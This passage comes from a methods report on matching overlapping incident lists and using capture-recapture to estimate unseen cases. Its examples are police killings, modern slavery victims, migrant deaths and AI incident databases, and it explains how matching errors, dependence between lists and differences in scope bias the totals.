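The estimate of the ARD program's coverage varied by less than two percentage points across the 1,000 runs, so the random choices made little difference. An error repeated in every run would not show up in this variation. Most of the unmatched ARD killings were never scored, because the SHR had no record with the same agency, sex and year. Police rarely kill women, and Banks and colleagues thought few records had the wrong year, so whether a match was possible usually depended on the agency code.

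If city police and sheriff's deputies both fired at a man, and the two systems attributed his death to different agencies, all 1,000 runs would count him twice. RTI could not tell how many such errors the codes contained, or whether they raised or lowered the coverage estimate. Many of the unmatched killings were probably real gaps in reporting, but there is no way to distinguish those from coding errors in the data.

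Missing information about race also made matching harder. Hispanic origin was missing from 53% of SHR records for 2003–11, and Hispanic people in the ARD data were less likely than people in other known groups to be matched with certainty. RTI repeated the analysis for five states that usually recorded Hispanic origin, including California and Texas. Its high estimate of ARD coverage was 72% in those states, compared with 49% nationally. Better matching might explain part of that difference, but RTI suspected that other features of those states, such as the size of their police agencies and their reporting rules, also contributed.

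The standard for accepting a match also made a large difference. RTI counted probable matches, which gave an average overlap of 1,681 killings. Counting only certain matches would have reduced the overlap to about 1,120 and raised the number of separate killings on the two lists from 5,324 to nearly 5,900.

### Merging three AI databases

Allmendinger and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem in September 2026, when they merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They first defined an incident as one harmful event or one continuous episode, including any later investigation, lawsuit, fine or recall. They then merged the records in several stages.

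They started with the easiest matches, joining entries that cited the same news article or the same AIID number. A language model then read the summaries of the AIM events still not linked to an AIID or AIAAIC entry and kept only those in which AI had helped cause actual harm.

Software then clustered entries whose dates were within 45 days of each other and whose titles and summaries used similar words. The similarity score gave rare words more weight and ran from 0, for no words in common, to 1. The researchers set the threshold at 0.2, low enough to group many entries that merely concern the same topic.

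A language model then divided each cluster into incidents. It was instructed to join reports of the same occurrence and to keep apart separate events of the same kind, articles about trends, and similar harms by different companies or people. It was also to keep entries apart when a match was uncertain, because a false match erases an incident, while missing a match leaves a duplicate.

The model could not merge two AIID entries or two AIAAIC entries at this stage, because human editors had already decided that they were separate. Another check covered those pairs if their wording was similar enough, along with groups that the clustering might have split by mistake. Whenever the model classified a pair as the same incident, it classified the pair twice more without access to its first answer, and the final result was the majority of the three answers.

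The result was 9,001 incidents, with 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 that only AIM had.

The instruction to keep doubtful entries apart and the repeated checks protect against false matches. But a pair that the model wrongly judged to be different was not checked again, so the 9,001 probably include some duplicates. Allmendinger and colleagues also compared the model's labels, such as the type of harm, with a human coder's on 100 incidents, but that comparison did not cover the matching.

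A few duplicates matter little if a researcher only wants a minimum count of harms, because so many harms go unreported, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Duplicates matter more if the researcher wants to know how many incidents two databases share, because every missed match makes the overlap look smaller.

The 45-day window is the part of the method most likely to cause missed matches. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the date the harm began and the date a database listed, the listed date was later by a median of 117 days, and by 485 days or more for a quarter of them. If one database uses the date of the first harm and another uses the date of the news report, the two entries will often be too far apart to be clustered together, though a shared article can still join them.

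If the window were much longer, such as a year, nearly every story about a deepfake of the same politician could end up in one cluster, and the language model would have far more chances to merge stories about different events.

### Why AI incidents are harder to match

Unlike reports of police killings, many reports of AI harm do not name the victim. Suppose two local news sites report in the same week that a retired man in Ohio sent $9,000 to a caller who had cloned his grandson's voice. The stories would use much the same words whether they described one man or two, so a similarity score couldn't distinguish the two cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had a similar difficulty with posts on X, since two programmers who lost files to the same coding assistant in the same month might write nearly identical complaints.

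Some AI incidents also last for months or years, and databases may divide them into entries differently. AIID has one entry for Russia's use of AI in disinformation campaigns against Western support for Ukraine, and a separate entry for one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Paeth and colleagues explain that editors can give a single fake its own entry if the reporting is detailed enough, but that journalists often cover many fakes in one story about a campaign. If another database listed 20 videos from such a campaign separately, none of its entries would be the same as AIID's broad entry, though all 20 would be part of it. A matching method that only labels records "same" or "different" can't record that relationship well.

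The problem also arises when one system harms many people in the same way. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed calling the repeated cases "variants" of one incident. In their example, if facial recognition software at Israeli checkpoints misidentified many Palestinians, each error after the first would be a variant, and editors would not need to research every one from scratch. The label would at least show that an entry for one misidentified person belongs to a larger incident.

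A lawsuit can make one incident look like two, because articles about the lawsuit may share hardly any details with the first reports. The first article about a chatbot user's death might give his age and home town but not the name of the product, while an article about the lawsuit two years later might name the company, the court and his parents.

### What databases should record

In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined AIID and AIAAIC in 2024 and found only six fields in common: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. Each database assigns its own incident numbers, which leaves five fields that help with matching. Only AIID had a field for who was harmed, and only AIAAIC had fields for the country and the system's name.

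The OECD has proposed a standard form that would close some of these gaps. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, seven of them compulsory. The compulsory items include supporting material such as links to articles, which Allmendinger and colleagues used first when matching entries. But the date of the first known occurrence, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisations responsible are optional, and the form has no specific field for the incident's number in another database. Perset and colleagues designed the form to be short, and say that anyone who adopts it may make more items compulsory.

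A database that wants others to be able to match its entries should record at least the following:

| Field | How it helps |
|---|---|
| The incident's number in other databases | Identifies a match immediately |
| Links to all sources, and court case numbers | Joins entries based on the same article or lawsuit, even years apart |
| Separate dates for the first harm, the first report and any legal action | Prevents someone from comparing the date of a harm with the date of a lawsuit |
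| Whether each date is exact, approximate or only a latest possible date | Shows how wide a gap between two dates to allow |
| Country and, if known, town | Separates similar frauds or crashes |
| System name and version, developer and deployer | Separates similar failures of different products |
| Number of people harmed and, for a single victim, sex and approximate age | Partly makes up for a missing name |
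| Whether the entry covers one event, a series or part of another entry | Shows when one entry contains another |

Listing the numbers that other databases give the same event would save the most work. Cybersecurity already has a shared numbering system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives a software flaw one number that companies, researchers and governments can all cite. McGregor and colleagues proposed something similar for AI, with a code for the database followed by numbers for the incident and the variant. The third variant of an imaginary AIID incident 5000 would be AIID:5000.3. Their scheme assumed a network of cooperating databases, which McGregor acknowledges has yet to develop. Someone would still have to decide that two entries describe the same event, but with shared numbers other researchers wouldn't have to repeat that work.

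Details about victims need more care. Neighbours may be able to identify the target of a sexual deepfake from a town, an age and a date. In such cases, a database could publish only the country and an age range, and let researchers request the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

Researchers who merge databases should also publish which entries they joined and why. Readers who disagree with a match could then undo it and recalculate the total, or apply a stricter standard to the whole list, as they can roughly do with RTI's certain and probable matches.

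## Estimating unseen cases from overlapping lists

Once a researcher has matched two lists, she can use the size of the overlap to roughly estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists count fish in the same way. Suppose one nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 80, of which 20 have marks. Marked fish make up a quarter of the second catch, so the 100 she marked are probably about a quarter of all the fish, and the lake holds about 400.

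Statisticians call this method capture-recapture, or multiple systems estimation when they apply it to lists of people. Let A and B be the numbers of cases on two lists, M the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, a case on list B is exactly as likely to be on list A as any other case is. The share of list B that also appears on list A is then an estimate of list A's coverage of all cases:

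M / B = A / N, and therefore N = A × B / M.

For the years it studied, RTI estimated that 1,939 killings by police were only in the ARD data, 1,704 were only in the SHR and 1,681 were in both. The ARD data therefore included 1,681 of the SHR's 3,385 killings, or 49.7%. If the ARD program also recorded 49.7% of all killings, the total was

3,620 × 3,385 / 1,681 ≈ 7,290.

The two lists together had 5,324 killings, so about 1,966 were on neither. The same number comes directly from 1,939 × 1,704 / 1,681.

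Banks and colleagues did this calculation separately for groups of people of similar age and race, then added the results to get their published total of 7,427, or 928 a year. Their 95% confidence interval for the ARD program's coverage was 47.3% to 50.2%, or a total of about 7,200 to 7,700. That range is narrow because it accounts for chance and uncertain matches, but not for the possibility that the formula's assumptions are wrong.

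### What the formula assumes

| Assumption | How it can fail | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists draw on the same closed set of cases | Each list covers places or periods that the other does not | Too high |
| The matches are correct | The researcher misses true matches | Too high |
| | The researcher joins records of different cases | Too low |
| Every entry is genuine | One list has duplicates or cases outside the definition | Too high |
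| The lists are independent | Being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other | Too low |
| | Being on one list makes a case less likely to be on the other | Too high |
| Every case has the same chance of being listed | The same cases are hard for both lists to find | Too low |
| | Each list favours cases that the other tends to miss | Too high |

Suppose 100 cases occur in every three-month period. One list has all the cases from January to June, and another has all those from April to September. Each list has 200 cases and they share 100, so the formula gives 400, though only 300 cases occurred from January to September. RTI avoided this mistake by limiting both files to killings by state and local police in the same eight years. Florida had sent the FBI nothing, so RTI added Florida killings from a separate collection. BJS also searched both files for duplicates and found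 some people listed twice in the ARD file, with their first and last names swapped.

Matching errors can change the estimate substantially because the formula divides by the overlap. If the true overlap was 1,681 and RTI had missed a tenth of the matches, it would have found 1,513, and the estimate would have risen to about 8,100. Counting only the matches RTI was certain of, about 1,120, would have raised the estimate by half, to about 10,900. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that including the probable matches presents the ARD program's coverage in the best light.

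Unequal chances of being listed are harder to deal with. Imagine 1,000 killings, of which 500 happened in front of witnesses and 500 did not. Each list has 80% of the witnessed killings and 20% of the others, and within each group the lists are independent. Both lists then have 500 killings. They share 320 of the witnessed killings and 20 of the others, so the formula gives

500 × 500 / 340 ≈ 735,

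which is more than a quarter too low. If the researcher knows which killings had witnesses, she can apply the formula to each group separately. She gets 400 × 400 / 320 = 500 for the first group and 100 × 100 / 20 = 500 for the second, and the error disappears.

BJS grouped the killings for this reason, but it could use only the demographic details that both files recorded. Grouping by age and race raised the total by just 137. That could mean unequal chances of being recorded were a small problem, or that the chances depended on something the files did not record, such as whether anyone had filmed the killing. Statisticians have developed more flexible ways to use recorded details, even when some are missing, but none can group cases by a characteristic that nobody recorded. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies one of these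 methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict.

The formula still works if killings have unequal chances of being recorded on only one of the lists. If the ARD program had been equally likely to find every killing, the formula would have worked even if the SHR had been much more likely to include killings in big cities.

### How much list dependence could matter

Statisticians often measure dependence between two lists with an odds ratio, written θ:

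θ = (number on both × number on neither) / (number only on A × number only on B).

A θ of 1 means that the lists are independent. Above 1, a case on one list is more likely than other cases to be on the other. Rearranging the formula for the police data gives

unseen killings = θ × (1,939 × 1,704 / 1,681).

| θ | Unseen killings | Total killings | Share unseen | Share of killings missing from the SHR that the ARD data included |
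|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,966 | 7,290 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 3,931 | 9,255 | 42% | 33% |
| 3 | 5,897 | 11,221 | 53% | 25% |

The last column shows what each value of θ would mean in practice. The ARD data included half of the killings in the SHR. If θ was 2, the ARD data included only a third of the killings that the SHR lacked.

All three rows fit the data perfectly. Two lists provide only three counts, which are too few to work out both θ and the number of unseen killings.

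Banks and colleagues argued that reporting a death to one system might make officials either more or less likely to report it to the other, so this behaviour probably introduced little error. They accepted, however, that unequal chances of being listed had probably made their total too low. In *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* (2015), Ball and Lum, who worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that estimates deaths in conflicts, called 928 killings a year "a bare minimum". They noted that many states had found deaths for the ARD program through the news, and that a killing prominent enough to make the news was probably more likely to be in the FBI's SHR too. Four states had also used another federal database, which might have supplied some of the SHR's information. In HRDAG's *Violence in Blue* (2016), Ball also suggested that police are more willing to report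 a killing to the FBI when they know the FBI will hear about it anyway.

Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, tried to estimate the size of the effect. They couldn't measure θ in the American data, so they used values from records of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where researchers had three to five lists. They divided each country's records by period and region, left out groups with too little data, and estimated the dependence between every pair of lists. They then put each estimate into the formula for the American data.

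Most pairs of lists were positively dependent, from 68% of pairs in Syria to 93% in Kosovo. The resulting American totals centred on about 10,000 killings over the eight years, or 1,250 a year, with 47% on neither list. That corresponds to a θ of about 2.4. Lum and Ball considered Colombia the most relevant comparison because it had one list from the national police and another from news and human rights reports, much like the SHR and ARD data.

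The correction depends on whether American police records resemble records from countries at war or recovering from it. Relatives of people killed in a civil war may be too frightened to speak to anyone, which would keep the death off every list. American families sometimes fear the police too, but reporters can usually publish what they learn. However, the results were fairly similar across the five countries despite their very different conflicts, so the correction is less likely to reflect one unusual case.

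Some features of the American data suggest a lower θ. The SHR was better at including agencies that had a killing every year, while the ARD data included more agencies with only occasional killings. Lists that tend to cover different agencies overlap less, which raises the estimate. Missed matches, which RTI could not rule out, also reduce the measured overlap and raise the estimate.

Fatal Encounters provides a partial check. It lists 878 deaths for 2009, excluding vehicle pursuits and suicides. If police killed 1,250 people that year, the database is missing about three in ten. By comparison, Feldman and colleagues estimated that The Counted missed only 7% in 2015. Fatal Encounters may well be less complete for 2009, because its researchers had to search old news archives years later. It would also miss any killing that never reached the news, so the comparison can't prove that 1,250 is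 wrong. But it makes 10,000 look more like a high estimate for the eight years than a central one.

### Why nearly complete lists are safer

Dependence does less damage when the lists already contain most of the cases. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, derived a formula for the error that a wrong assumption about dependence causes in large samples. For two lists that a researcher wrongly treats as independent, it reduces to

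relative error = share of cases unseen × (1/θ − 1).

If θ is 2 and 42% of cases are unseen, the estimate is about 21% too low. If only 5% are unseen, the same dependence makes the estimate 2.5% too low.

This explains why Feldman and colleagues' estimate for 2015 rose by only 6% when they used a dependence value from Syria, equivalent to a θ of about 2.5. A slightly smaller θ raised the older BJS estimate by more than a third. Capture-recapture is therefore most reliable when the lists already include most cases.

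### Agencies that appear on neither list

RTI made a separate adjustment for police agencies that had killed someone but appeared in neither system. It applied the two-list formula to agencies instead of killings, using the numbers of agencies in the ARD data, in the SHR and in both to estimate how many agencies had at least one killing. It then increased the number of killings in the same proportion. The published coverage figures imply an increase of about 34%, from 7,427 killings to about 9,900.

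This adjustment assumes that the missing agencies had as many killings, on average, as those in the data. They probably had fewer. Agencies in both systems averaged 5.2 killings and those in only one averaged 1.5, and agencies in neither were probably more like the second group. RTI therefore called the adjusted figure a worst case. But the true figure could be higher, because RTI could not group agencies by size or other characteristics when estimating how many were missing, and so may have underestimated their number. The adjustment also still assumes that the two lists of killings are independent.

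Lum and Ball's total and RTI's adjusted total are both close to 10,000, but they don't confirm each other because they correct for different problems and both start from the same 1,681 matches, so an error in the matching would shift both. Lum and Ball's figure is also the centre of a wide range, and with slightly more or less dependence between the lists it could easily have been 9,000 or 11,000.

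If both corrections are needed in full, the total should be higher than either correction gives alone. Lum and Ball warned that the true number could be 30% higher than their figure if the missing agencies had chosen not to report, and applying RTI's 34% increase to 10,000 gives 13,400. Ball's personal guess, which he did not present as a proper estimate, was 1,500 killings a year, or 12,000 over the eight years. But adding the corrections together may count some killings twice, because an agency that reports to neither system keeps its killings off both lists, which is itself a cause of list dependence.

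### What a third list adds

With three lists, a researcher can measure some of the dependence instead of borrowing it from another country. Here is an invented example:

| | On A and B | Only on A | Only on B | On neither A nor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On list C | 60 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Not on list C | 50 | 100 | 100 | ? |

The three lists have 420 different cases. The top row is complete, because list C supplies the cases that A and B both miss. Among the cases on list C, the odds ratio between A and B is

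(60 × 40) / (30 × 40) = 2,

so A and B are positively dependent. If the odds ratio is also 2 among the cases that are not on list C, the missing number is

2 × 100 × 100 / 50 = 400,

and the total is 820. Applying the two-list formula to each pair would have given much lower totals, between 425 and 545.

The weak point is the assumption that the odds ratio is the same in both rows. If it were 1 in the bottom row, there would be 200 unseen cases and 620 in total; if it were 4, there would be 800 and 1,220. The seven known counts would be the same whatever the bottom-row ratio, so no test on them could show which ratio is right.

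Researchers usually handle several lists with a log-linear model, which expresses the logarithm of the expected number in each cell of the table as a sum of terms. For three lists, these are a starting value, one term for the size of each list, one for the dependence between each pair, and one for the interaction of all three. There are eight terms but only seven known counts, so researchers have to fix one term. They normally set the three-way interaction to zero, which is the same as assuming equal odds ratios in the two rows. The simplest model also sets all the pairwise terms to zero, which makes the lists independent. *Counting the uncounted* (2026), which re-estimates killings in Guatemala from three lists, describes that model as sometimes fully adequate.

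Adding lists never removes the need for an assumption. Five lists, for example, give 31 counts, but the full model has 32 terms. The assumption also becomes harder to understand as lists are added. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that with three lists it concerns odds ratios, while with four it concerns ratios of odds ratios, which few people could judge from their knowledge of how the lists were made. Other models sort cases into hidden groups with different chances of being listed, but they need at least twice as many lists as groups to determine the total.

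Data on the 1999 Kosovo war show how much the assumption can matter. Four organisations' lists contained 4,400 civilian deaths in all. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues first assumed only that the four-way interaction was zero, and estimated 16,941 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 5,304 to 28,579. They then made a different assumption, that two of the lists were independent. One came from interviews by an American Bar Association project and had 1,528 deaths. The other came from Human Rights Watch and had 685. They shared 108, so the total was

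1,528 × 685 / 108 ≈ 9,691,

with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308.

The researchers preferred the second assumption because the two organisations had interviewed refugees in similar places, and neither had tried to include or avoid people who had spoken to the other. But Human Rights Watch had chosen some areas because of earlier reports of abuses, which might have made its list overlap more with the other. The researchers therefore recalculated the total with mild positive dependence, and got 10,534 deaths with a θ of about 1.1 and 12,942 with a θ of about 1.4. Two studies that used other data had estimated 8,000 and 12,000, so they did not settle the question either.

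Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that researchers who can't justify an assumption for their lists should not publish an estimate. That seems too strict if readers would otherwise treat the number of listed cases as the total. Readers would learn more from a range of estimates under several stated assumptions, such as the paper's range for Kosovo.

### The dispute over modern slavery estimates

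Statisticians have argued about these methods for nearly two centuries. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian pioneer of social statistics, promoted an early version for population censuses but gave it up after a critic questioned its assumptions. The most detailed recent argument is about counting victims of modern slavery, including trafficking and forced labour, in the United Kingdom.

In 2014 the British government published the statistician Bernard Silverman's estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery, which helped make the case for the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Silverman used 2013 records kept by the police, local authorities, charities and others. In the five-list version of the data, only 221 of the 2,744 people appeared on more than one list, so dependence between lists could be estimated only from those 221 people.

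Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, objected that the original analysis had added pairwise interactions to its model one at a time and kept only those that were statistically significant. This gave a total of 11,313, with an interval from 9,889 to 13,063. When Whitehead and colleagues included all ten pairwise interactions, the total hardly changed, at 11,233, but the interval widened to between 6,155 and 20,761. The original interval had not accounted for the uncertainty in choosing the model.

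To see how much this mattered, they simulated 10,000 sets of lists for which they knew the true answer. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true answer in about 95% of such trials. The intervals from the step-by-step method contained it in 39.1% of trials, compared with 94.4% for the model with all ten interactions.

They also objected to leaving out all interactions between three lists. They started with a model that included these interactions and removed terms that contributed little, which left two three-way interactions. The estimate fell to 5,552, with an interval from 4,407 to 7,485 that did not overlap with the original interval. Two standard measures for comparing the models gave opposite rankings. In simulations with three-way interactions, the original method's intervals never contained the true number. The data were too sparse to support a model with every three-way interaction.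 With small adjustments to some of the zero counts, that model gave an interval from 2,751 to 64,373.

Whitehead and colleagues also cited two capture-recapture estimates of the number of trafficking victims in the Netherlands in 2014. The first was 17,812 and the later one was 7,840, and again the intervals did not overlap.

Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. According to Whitehead and colleagues' published response (2020), Vincent and colleagues argued that the criticism would "disqualify the entire field of statistical modelling", and that a fair simulation would have left out the interactions that the original analysis found non-significant. The first point has some merit, because choosing a simpler model is a normal way to get a usable answer from limited data, and a model with every possible term may give an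 interval too wide to be useful. But the interval for a simpler model should reflect how the researcher chose that model.

Silverman and other supporters of the method have partly fixed that problem by repeating the choice of model on many resampled versions of the data, which widens the British interval to between 9,300 and 14,300. In one simulation, the corrected intervals contained the true value 90% of the time, compared with 61% without the correction. Silverman (2019) had already found, in *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, that a small proportion of possible models gave rather different answers, and proposed a more stable Bayesian method. Whitehead and colleagues replied that both approaches still set the three-way interactions to zero. If that shared assumption is wrong, even a stable estimate may be inaccurate.

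Binette and Steorts tested the methods against known totals. The local authorities' list had 94 people, 40 of whom were also on at least one other list. They used only those 40 people's records on the other lists to estimate the local authorities' total. A good method should give an answer near 94. They repeated this with other lists from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia, for 11 tests in all.

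Binette and Steorts compared four methods and, after excluding one test in which the lists did not overlap, found that the estimates were typically 16% to 41% too low. The 95% intervals contained the true total in 60% to 90% of tests, depending on the method. They found this encouraging because the lower ends of the intervals were nearly always below the true total. A model that treated the lists as independent did no worse than the more complicated ones, perhaps because the lists shared too few people for those models to measure dependence.

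The test is easier than the real problem because everyone in it had come to the attention of at least one organisation, and victims whom nobody has found may be different. Binette and Steorts also calculated how the estimate changes when some people are much harder to find than others. In one plausible case, with three-quarters of the population unseen, the estimate was half the true number, and using six lists instead of three barely helped. With two lists, this variation always makes the estimate too low if people who are less likely to appear on one list are also less likely to appear on the other. With three or more lists, it can make the estimate too low or too high.

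The lists could also become less useful once organisations know that statisticians are comparing them. Whitehead and colleagues expected agencies to notice the inconsistencies and start sharing information, which would help victims but make the lists more dependent on one another. They suggested instead tracking the number of known victims over time and allowing for known changes in detection. This avoids the modelling assumptions, but someone still has to judge how much of any rise comes from better detection.

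British officials have not settled on a policy for using this method. In a 2020 blog post for the Office for National Statistics (ONS), *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK*, Silverman described his estimate as "always tentative" and probably conservative. That month, the ONS recommended against repeating the method, citing changes in the data sources and problems with the statistical model.

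Five years later, *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review for the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, recommended using the method again every three years, calling it the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the total. The review came from the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, where Silverman had worked on the method. It lists five earlier British estimates that range from 8,300 to 136,000 and used different definitions and methods.

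The review also found that when several organisations refer the same person to the Home Office, officials merge the referrals into one record. This prevents double counting, but it also erases the overlap that capture-recapture relies on. The review recommends that the Home Office stop merging referrals and record the source of each one.

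## Whether capture-recapture can work for AI incidents

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. Researchers have merged the three main databases and removed duplicates, but they have not used the overlap to estimate how many incidents are missing from all three.

*The Agent Incident Registry* catalogues failures and security flaws involving AI agents. Researchers gathered 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, then merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They decided against capture-recapture, concluding that the duplicates could not show how many events nobody had disclosed or found, because the sources overlapped and were not a random sample.

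*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a similar plan that aviation researchers abandoned. They had merged official accident records from many countries and wanted to compare the result with two global compilations, the Aviation Safety Network and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. But they had already imported both compilations into their own database, so the overlap would only have shown that their software had read the same files. A more complicated statistical model would not have helped, because such models can allow for dependence between separate lists but not for a database that already contains the list it is compared with.

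AI incident databases have a milder form of this problem. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, they matched some records by a shared AIID number, so some entries in the other databases apparently refer to AIID. If an editor of another database found an incident by reading AIID, its presence in both is little evidence that a separate search would have found it.

### What news-based lists can estimate

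The databases also depend on the same kind of source. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled three collections of AI incidents, including AIM and AIAAIC, and noted that all three consisted of incidents reported in the news media.

Suppose that AI causes 10,000 harms in a year and journalists report 2,000 of them. AIID includes half of the reported harms and AIM includes 60%, and neither database affects what the other includes. AIID then has 1,000 incidents, AIM has 1,200, and they share 600. The two-list formula gives

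1,000 × 1,200 / 600 = 2,000.

The estimate of about 2,000 matches the number of harms that reached the news. The other 8,000 have no effect on the calculation, and adding AIAAIC as a third news-based list would not reveal them. Each pair of lists would again give an estimate of about 2,000, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation that the estimate is right.

A real estimate would probably be too low even for reported harms, because databases tend to find and miss the same incidents. Every database can easily find a chatbot scandal that appears in 50 newspapers, but a fraud that appears in one local paper is hard for any of them to find.

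Editors' interests can have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. AIID searched local outlets in Kosovo. If AIM's news service does not carry those outlets, the search would have lengthened AIID's list without adding to the overlap between the two lists.

### Differences in scope and dates

Capture-recapture requires both lists to cover the same set of cases. The three databases differ in how they treat near misses, and AIAAIC also accepts controversies. For example, Agarwal and Nene examined an AIAAIC entry about the material Adobe used to train its Firefly image generator. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from synthetic speech, reports that AIAAIC classifies its entries as systems, incidents, issues or data, and that only the incidents are harms or hazards.

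If a researcher compared the databases without removing the other entries, each AIAAIC controversy that AIID would never accept would count as an incident AIID had missed. The overlap would look too small, and the estimate would be too high.

Lists of AI systems used by governments show how hard a small overlap can be to interpret. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compares France's national inventory with the French entries in PSTW, a transnational repository. The reported percentages imply about 120 systems on the first list and 80 on the second, with 17 on both. The two-list formula would give

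120 × 80 / 17 ≈ 565.

That could mean France has several hundred systems that neither list includes. It could also mean that the people compiling the two lists looked for different kinds of system, which would fit the researchers' finding that national and transnational lists overlapped selectively.

Dates cause a similar error. Abraham and colleagues note that databases typically record AI incidents by the date of the report, which can be days to months after the event. Suppose two databases each list 400 incidents for 2025 and share 200 of them, which gives an estimate of 800. If one database dates 20 of the shared incidents to 2026, and dates to 2025 another 20 incidents from 2024 that were reported late, its total stays at 400. But the overlap falls to 180, and the estimate rises to about 890.

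### How duplicates and composite stories inflate the estimate

The chatbot study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how far uncleaned entries can overstate the number of cases. For 2025, its 12 matches in AIID included only six individual cases, and its 77 matches in AIM included only three.

Suppose that two of those three cases were also among AIID's six. (This overlap is invented.) With the original entries, the formula would give

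12 × 77 / 2 = 462.

With only the individual cases, it would give

6 × 3 / 2 = 9.

Cleaning the lists reduces the estimate by 98%. Even the lower figure would be unreliable, because it depends on two shared cases. With one shared case the estimate would be 18, and with three it would be six.

A count of nine people whose cases made the news would not contradict the study's estimate of 4 million bad conversations that year, because the first is a number of people, not conversations. But anyone who presented the nine as the number of people harmed would be badly wrong.

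### A worked example with the merged databases

Allmendinger and colleagues' merged set is the best available starting point for a larger estimate. Treat AIID and AIAAIC, whose editors choose incidents in similar ways, as one list of 2,872 incidents. AIM is the second list. It has 6,129 incidents that the first list lacks, plus an unknown number that both have, which we can call *x*. The estimated total is

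2,872 × (6,129 + *x*) / *x*.

The published totals do not reveal *x*, so the values in this table are invented:

| Incidents on both lists (invented) | AIM's total | Estimated total | Estimated number on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6,629 | 38,100 | 29,100 |
| 1,000 | 7,129 | 20,500 | 11,500 |
| 1,500 | 7,629 | 14,600 | 5,600 |
| 2,000 | 8,129 | 11,700 | 2,700 |

All four rows fit the 9,001 incidents in the merged set. The estimated number of unseen incidents varies more than tenfold depending on the size of the overlap, which the researchers had no reason to highlight because they were studying company disclosures. They released their data and the instructions they gave the language model, so someone else could repeat the matching and count the overlap.

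That count would still contain matching errors. The model's rule is to keep doubtful entries apart, which makes the overlap look smaller. Suppose the two lists share 1,500 incidents and the model found only 1,200 of them, missing a fifth. AIM's total is 6,129 + 1,200 = 7,329. The formula gives about 17,500, a quarter more than the 14,000 it would give with all 1,500 matches.

The shared news sources, by contrast, make the estimate too low. If the odds ratio between the lists is 2, then with all 1,500 matches, the number of incidents on neither list is about 10,700 instead of 5,300, and the true total is 19,400.

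In this example the researcher would publish 17,500, which is only about 10% too low because two large errors happen to offset each other. If the odds ratio were 4, the true total would be about 30,000 and the same figure would be more than 40% too low. The researcher can't tell from the two lists alone which case is closer to the truth.

The researchers also screened the two databases differently, which would affect the result. They screened unlinked AIM entries for actual harm but did not screen out AIID's near misses. If both databases had recorded the same near miss but cited different articles, the AIM entry could be removed while the AIID entry remained. The formula would then wrongly count that event as missing from AIM.

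Someone could fix that by applying one definition to both lists. But even with perfect matching, the result would estimate only the number of harmful events from January 2016 to September 2026 that were likely to attract the kind of news coverage these databases use.

### Harms with no chance of being listed

Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses credit to 5,000 people in a year. They all get the same letter and have no reason to suspect a mistake, so nobody complains. No journalist hears about it, and the lender doesn't check. These refusals have no chance of entering AIID, AIAAIC, AIM or any other list that depends on someone noticing a problem.

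If the number of wrongful refusals rose to 50,000, the lists and their overlap would stay the same, and so would the estimate. A fourth or fifth database wouldn't change this unless it had a new way to discover the refusals.

If one in 1,000 applicants discovered the mistake and complained, about five of the 5,000 cases might be reported. A statistician could try to allow for the low chance of discovery, although five cases would be very little data. If no case could be reported, any number of hidden refusals would be consistent with the data.

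An audit could reveal such harms. If a regulator obtained the lender's records and reassessed every refusal, it might find nearly all 5,000. Nobody would then need capture-recapture to count them at this lender, but competing lenders' mistakes would still be hidden.

Even when a database includes a system, the count can leave out people the system harmed, depending on what counts as an incident. McGregor and colleagues proposed that "variants" of an incident could also cover models that produce thousands of unreported incidents. But if the lender's faulty software counted as one incident, a capture-recapture estimate could get the number of incidents right without measuring how many people the software had harmed.

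### A precedent from deaths at sea

Migrant deaths in the Mediterranean raise several of the same difficulties as AI incidents. Many happen out of sight, reports come from organisations that share information, and one event can harm hundreds of people. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many deaths were missing from the Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's International Organization for Migration.

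The project had 1,562 fatal incidents on the route from 2014 to 2025, with 25,712 people dead or missing. It also noted who had reported each incident. Zens and Sigman used those notes to divide one database into four lists:

| Source of report | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|
| UN and other international organisations | 72% |
| News media | 30% |
| Charities and other non-governmental groups | 17% |
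| Governments and coast guards | 11% |

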